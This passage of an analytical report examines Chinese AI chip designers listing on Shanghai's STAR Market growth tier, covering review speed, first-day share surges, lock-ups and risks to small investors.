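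Tencent's repeated orders are some evidence of the quality of Enflame's chips, because Tencent runs large data centres and has good reason to want chips that work. But Tencent also gains when Enflame's shares rise in value, so it could favour the company for that reason. An outside investor would learn more from large orders by Tencent's competitors, who have no such interest.

Enflame lost 1.16 billion yuan in 2025, according to Global Times' *China's GPU unicorn Enflame Technology gains STAR Market IPO approval* (2026), and had accumulated losses of 4.4 billion. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 1.12 billion yuan, more than in all of 2025, and it forecast 2.3 to 3 billion for the first nine months. The company expected its first annual profit in 2026 or 2027. If it is profitable in 2026 even without one-off gains, it can leave the growth tier in spring 2027, little more than half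 a year after joining.

The table compares the three companies.

| | Moore Threads | MetaX | Enflame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing standard | Second | Fourth | Second or fourth, judging by its revenue |
| Start of trading | 5 December 2025 | December 2025 | 11 September 2026 |
| Revenue in 2024 | 438 million yuan | 743 million yuan | 722 million yuan |
| Net loss in last full year before listing | 1.62 billion yuan (2024) | 1.41 billion yuan (2024) | 1.16 billion yuan (2025) |
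| Money sought | 8 billion yuan | 3.9 billion yuan | 6 billion yuan |
| Main use of the money | AI, graphics and combined chips; working capital | New generations of GPUs | Fifth and sixth generations of AI chips |
| Dependence on large customers | Top five: over 80% of revenue | Top five: 71% of sales in 2024 | Tencent alone: 83.8% of revenue in 2025 |

### Other chip companies

The SSE was also reviewing an application from Zhaoxin in September 2025. Zhaoxin designs central processors (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run ordinary software, so it is less directly an AI company than the other three. Shenzhen's ChiNext board accepted its first unprofitable applicant, the data storage company Dapu Microelectronics, on 27 June 2025.

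The memory chip makers, whose products AI data centres need in large amounts, are much larger than the chip designers. They run their own factories, so they need far more capital than a designer that pays others to make its chips. CXMT had listed by August 2026. That month, its competitor Yangtze Memory Technologies applied to raise about $4.6 billion on the STAR Market, Global Times reported.

Biren, another GPU designer, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The Chinese press calls Biren, Moore Threads, MetaX and Enflame the "four little dragons" of AI chips. Two of Biren's closest competitors had started trading in Shanghai the month before, and it is unclear why Biren chose Hong Kong instead. Preparing a listing takes many months, so Biren probably had to choose before it knew whether Shanghai would approve an unprofitable AI chip designer.

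## What the results show about funding, pricing and investor risk

By 1 November 2026, eleven newly registered companies had joined the growth tier. The tier then had 37 members, according to 东方财富网's *科创成长层37家公司营收增长51.73% 亏损同比收窄九成 9家扭亏为盈* (2026). That matches the 32 existing companies plus the eleven new ones, minus the six that were due to leave in the spring. In late August, Yicai Global's *Investment Bankers Deny Rumors of Tighter IPO Scrutiny for Unprofitable Firms* (2026) reported that 64 unprofitable companies had listed on the STAR Market since it opened, ten more than before the package. Enflame's listing two weeks later brought the increase to eleven.

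### How much new money the companies raised

At least four of the eleven are chip companies (Eswin, Moore Threads, MetaX and Enflame) and at least three are medical companies (Healthgen, BeBetter and Insight Lifetech). Healthgen and BeBetter used the fifth standard. Moore Threads, MetaX and Enflame, which design AI chips, used older standards and raised about 18 billion yuan in total.

The much larger sums reported in the press usually cover the whole STAR Market. For example, 中金在线's *11月IPO“控速* (2026) reports that 20 companies raised 97.5 billion yuan there in the first eleven months of 2026. That figure includes profitable companies, and a large part of it probably went to the memory chip maker CXMT.

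Not all of the new listings can be attributed to the package, because the first three companies had applied before it came out. Huang (2025) reported in *STAR Market's Fifth Set of Listing Standards Expansion Underway* that by September 2025 the SSE had accepted 15 new applications for the STAR Market, only four of them from unprofitable companies.

Later applications are better evidence of an effect. The SSE accepted 59 applications in the package's first year, including 24 from unprofitable companies and nine under the fifth standard, according to *科创板“1+6”改革显效 打造资本市场服务新质生产力主阵地* (何, 2026). It had accepted only four from unprofitable companies in the year after the 2024 measures.

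Some of this increase would probably have happened anyway, because 2026 was a good year for share offerings in general. IPOs in Hong Kong, where the package does not apply, raised HK$408 billion in the first eleven months, 57% more than a year earlier. The amount raised on the mainland grew faster, by 122% to 216 billion yuan, partly because of CXMT's huge offering.

The fast growth of the tier's companies, which supporters of the reform also cite, is weak evidence of the reform's effects because most of the companies listed years before it. In the first three quarters of 2026, their combined revenue rose 52% and their combined loss fell 92%, to 964 million yuan. The drug maker Dizal alone accounts for about 40% of the fall in losses.

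The older listings give a longer record. *资本市场助力“自主造血” 63家未盈利上市科创企业蝶变* (吴, 2026) covers 63 companies that had listed while unprofitable since 2020, 62 on the STAR Market and one on ChiNext. Together they raised more than 200 billion yuan, including 53 billion by the chip manufacturer SMIC. About 20 had become profitable by 2025. At the end of June 2026, Cambricon was worth more than 1 trillion yuan, while several others were worth less than 5 billion. A few very large companies dominate the totals, and an investor who picked one of the 63 at random could easily have ended up with a poor one.

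The chip designers may have needed manufacturing capacity more than money. Ma Jihua, an industry analyst, argued in Global Times' *China's semiconductor companies speed up IPOs in 2026* (2026) that the chip industry needs massive capital up front and that a share offering is the best way to raise it. Moore Threads' large advance payments to suppliers support his view. But money can't buy manufacturing capacity that US rules prevent the designers from using. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its checks on factories that make advanced chips for outside designers, which may delay the designers' products even when they have money and orders.

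The new money has also gone to fairly small suppliers. Chinese companies shipped about 1.65 million AI accelerator cards in their home market in 2025, and Huawei and T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, together made about two thirds of them, according to figures from the research firm IDC in 证券时报's *燧原科技开盘大涨188%！中一签可浮盈超13万元* (2026). Neither had raised money through the growth tier. The newly listed designers are so far a minor part of any effort to replace Nvidia's chips soon.

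### Faster reviews and the question of scrutiny

The table shows how long four companies waited between the SSE's acceptance of their application and their hearing before the listing committee.

| Company | Application accepted | Committee hearing | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthgen | 29 December 2022 | 1 July 2025 | 915 |
| Moore Threads | 30 June 2025 | 26 September 2025 | 88 |
| Unitree | 20 March 2026 | 1 June 2026 | 73 |
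| Enflame | Before 11 February 2026 | 15 June 2026 | More than 124 |

China Daily's *China's Unitree clears STAR market listing review in record 73 days* (2026) called the review of Unitree, a humanoid robot maker, one of the year's fastest in China. Moore Threads had the shortest wait of any company the STAR Market's committee cleared in 2025, according to *估值高达537亿元 摩尔线程靠啥撑？* (2025).

Healthgen is a poor baseline because it spent most of its 915 days waiting for the closure to end. The three-month limit in the rules is a fairer one. The SSE used to ignore that limit and now keeps to it, at least for some companies. Pre-review will make future comparisons harder, since part of the work happens before the public count of days begins.

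Fast approvals could mean that reviewers are lenient with companies the government favours. The SSE says a senior investor's backing does not lower its standard, and the numerical thresholds have not changed. Bankers who spoke to Yicai Global described more discretion than the written rules suggest. One said regulators concentrate on industry leaders and leave advisory committees and industry authorities to assess other applicants' technology. Another said meeting the basic requirements is not enough because the department that accepts applications also screens companies, though the rules describe only a paperwork check.

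The authorities can favour some companies without lowering any standard, by choosing which to let in and which to deal with first. There is less evidence that they review applications carelessly. All six companies that went before a mainland listing committee in November 2026 passed, but weak applicants tend to withdraw before they reach the committee. Of the 87 applications that ended without a listing in the first eleven months of 2026, 86 were withdrawn.

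One of them came from NewMed Medical, a maker of artificial heart valves that has never earned a profit. It withdrew in November, less than five months after the SSE accepted its application, according to 王 (2026), in *IPO月报｜11月A股首发上会数略有回升*. Its 2025 revenue was only 58 million yuan, so it had probably applied under the fifth standard. 金连接, which also withdrew its STAR Market application that month, had been picked for an on-site inspection two days after acceptance.

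### The rumours of August 2026

In August 2026, rumours spread that the exchanges were tightening approvals for unprofitable companies, but bankers denied this. One said policy had not changed, and that the earlier applicants had been few and well suited to the market, while a larger pool was bound to include some that fell short. Another thought companies had rushed to copy successful listings, and that the resulting rejections could create an "illusion of stricter scrutiny".

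NewMed's withdrawal fits this explanation, and Enflame's September listing shows that the authorities had not closed the market to loss-making companies. But the bankers have an interest in calming clients who might otherwise delay a listing.

New listings then slowed on every board. Nine companies listed on mainland exchanges in October and five in November. The November listings raised about 3 billion yuan, the least in any month since March 2025. Only one STAR Market applicant had a committee hearing in November. Meanwhile, 370 companies were waiting to list across the mainland exchanges, compared with 165 a year earlier.

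The slowdown looks a little like the summer of 2023, when the CSRC slowed listings in a weak market, because chip shares were falling this time too. But two slow months are too few to show a policy change, and profitable companies were also affected. Applicants still have reason to worry, because the last closure began without any change to the listing standards.

### Why Moore Threads' shares rose fivefold in a day

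Moore Threads sold its shares at 114.28 yuan each. On the first day they closed 425% higher, at about 600 yuan, a gain of roughly 486 yuan a share. For the whole offering:

486 yuan × 70 million shares ≈ 34 billion yuan

Buyers in Moore Threads' offering gained more than four times the 8 billion yuan that the company raised. If it could have sold shares at the closing price, it would have needed to issue only about 13 million to raise the same amount, and the new shareholders would have owned about 3% of the company instead of 15%.

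Many of the buyers could not sell that day because they had agreed to hold their shares for months. Later lock-up figures reported by Yicai imply that at most about 30 million shares could trade at first, so investors could have realized less than half of the 34 billion by selling.

One explanation is that the offer price was too low. The price depends on bids from institutional investors, and the SSE discards the highest ones. A fund that bids too high may therefore get no shares, while all successful bidders pay the same price, so funds have little reason to bid as much as they think the shares are worth. *燧原科技大涨188%，中一签赚超13万元，腾讯小米已布局* (李, 2026) reports that bids in Enflame's offering ranged from 14.36 to 159.32 yuan. The company sold its shares at 142.18 yuan, and trading opened at 410, more than two and a half times the highest bid.

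In late 2024, 38 private investors bought shares in Moore Threads at about 74.64 yuan each. The offer price a year later was 53% higher, although the company was still losing money. Cautious pricing can explain some of the jump after listing, but it seems unlikely that all those investors, and then the institutions, undervalued the company by a factor of five or more.

A shortage of tradable shares probably explains more. Only 30 million shares, about 6% of the company, could trade, and millions of people wanted them. On 7 September 2026 another 25.8 million became tradable and the price fell by 20%, the daily limit, as one would expect if scarcity had been holding it up. But when 186 million more became tradable on 7 December, the price fell at first and then closed 4.6% higher. The second release is a less clear test than the first, because several state-backed shareholders had already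 said they had no plans to sell and the company had announced a plan to buy back shares.

Speculation is harder to separate from scarcity, since a small supply makes it easier for excited buyers to push up the price. Even Global Times' *Boom in hard‑tech IPOs testifies to China's chip innovation drive* (2026), which warmly defended these listings, conceded that short-term sentiment may have inflated valuations. 财新网's *AI芯片公司燧原上市开盘涨188% 市值约1700亿元* (2026) reported that Enflame was valued at 171 times its annual sales on its first day of trading. Buyers at that price are counting on many years of rapid growth.

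The later share prices (in yuan) of the two companies that listed in 2025 show how far investor opinion has moved. The December price for MetaX is calculated from *沐曦股份盘中震荡拉升，一度大涨超12%* (每日经济新闻, 2026).

| | Moore Threads | MetaX |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price | 114.28 | About 105 |
| First-day close | About 600 | About 830 |
| 10 September 2026 | 364.05 | 493.80 |
| 25 November 2026 | 265 | 328.98 |
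| 4 December 2026 | 272.57 | About 396 |
| Change since offering | +139% | +278% |
| Change since first-day close | −55% | −52% |

The fall was uneven. At the end of June 2026 each company was worth more than 330 billion yuan, which puts Moore Threads' shares at about 700 yuan, well above their first-day close. The high first-day price was therefore more than a brief anomaly, since investors paid even more half a year later, before the shares fell.

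*流片不确定性升温，国产GPU四小龙股价集体重挫* (魏, 2026) attributes the late-November drop to the new US rule and to unconfirmed rumours that Samsung was checking Chinese chip designers more strictly. But both shares had already lost about 40% of their first-day value by 10 September, two months before the rule. Cambricon, which was already profitable, held up better over the summer and closed at 1,043.84 yuan on 10 September (郑, 2026, *上市首日开盘涨188%！燧原科技中一签浮盈超13万元*).

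The earliest backers did best. One fund put about 1.9 million yuan into Moore Threads in 2020, and its remaining stake was worth about 4.8 billion yuan on 7 December 2026. Returns like this may persuade other funds to back young companies, as Wu Qing hoped.

### Whether the warnings restrain small investors

About 4.83 million accounts applied for shares in Moore Threads. The online public portion of its offering was oversubscribed 4,126 times, according to KrASIA's *Moore Threads draws IPO rush*. Enflame's was oversubscribed about 6,109 times. The "U" mark, the risk statement and the asset requirement did not deter many people.

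Even an investor who fully understood the risks would have had good reason to apply. Applicants pay only if they win an allotment, and the shares usually jump on the first day. All five companies that listed on the mainland in November 2026 rose on their debut, and three more than doubled. A winner of 500 Moore Threads shares had a paper gain of about 243,000 yuan by the end of the first day.

Investors who buy after trading begins face the most risk. The asset requirement keeps out many households, but investors had still opened more than 11 million growth-tier accounts by June 2026, according to the Securities Times. The requirement may keep a loss from ruining these investors, but it does little to stop them from overpaying.

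The risk statement's warnings about profits and technology don't address the risk of overpaying very well. Moore Threads made a small profit in the third quarter of 2026, even excluding one-off items, and its revenue for the first nine months more than quadrupled from a year earlier. An investor who bought its shares at the first-day close and held them until 4 December 2026 still lost more than half their money.
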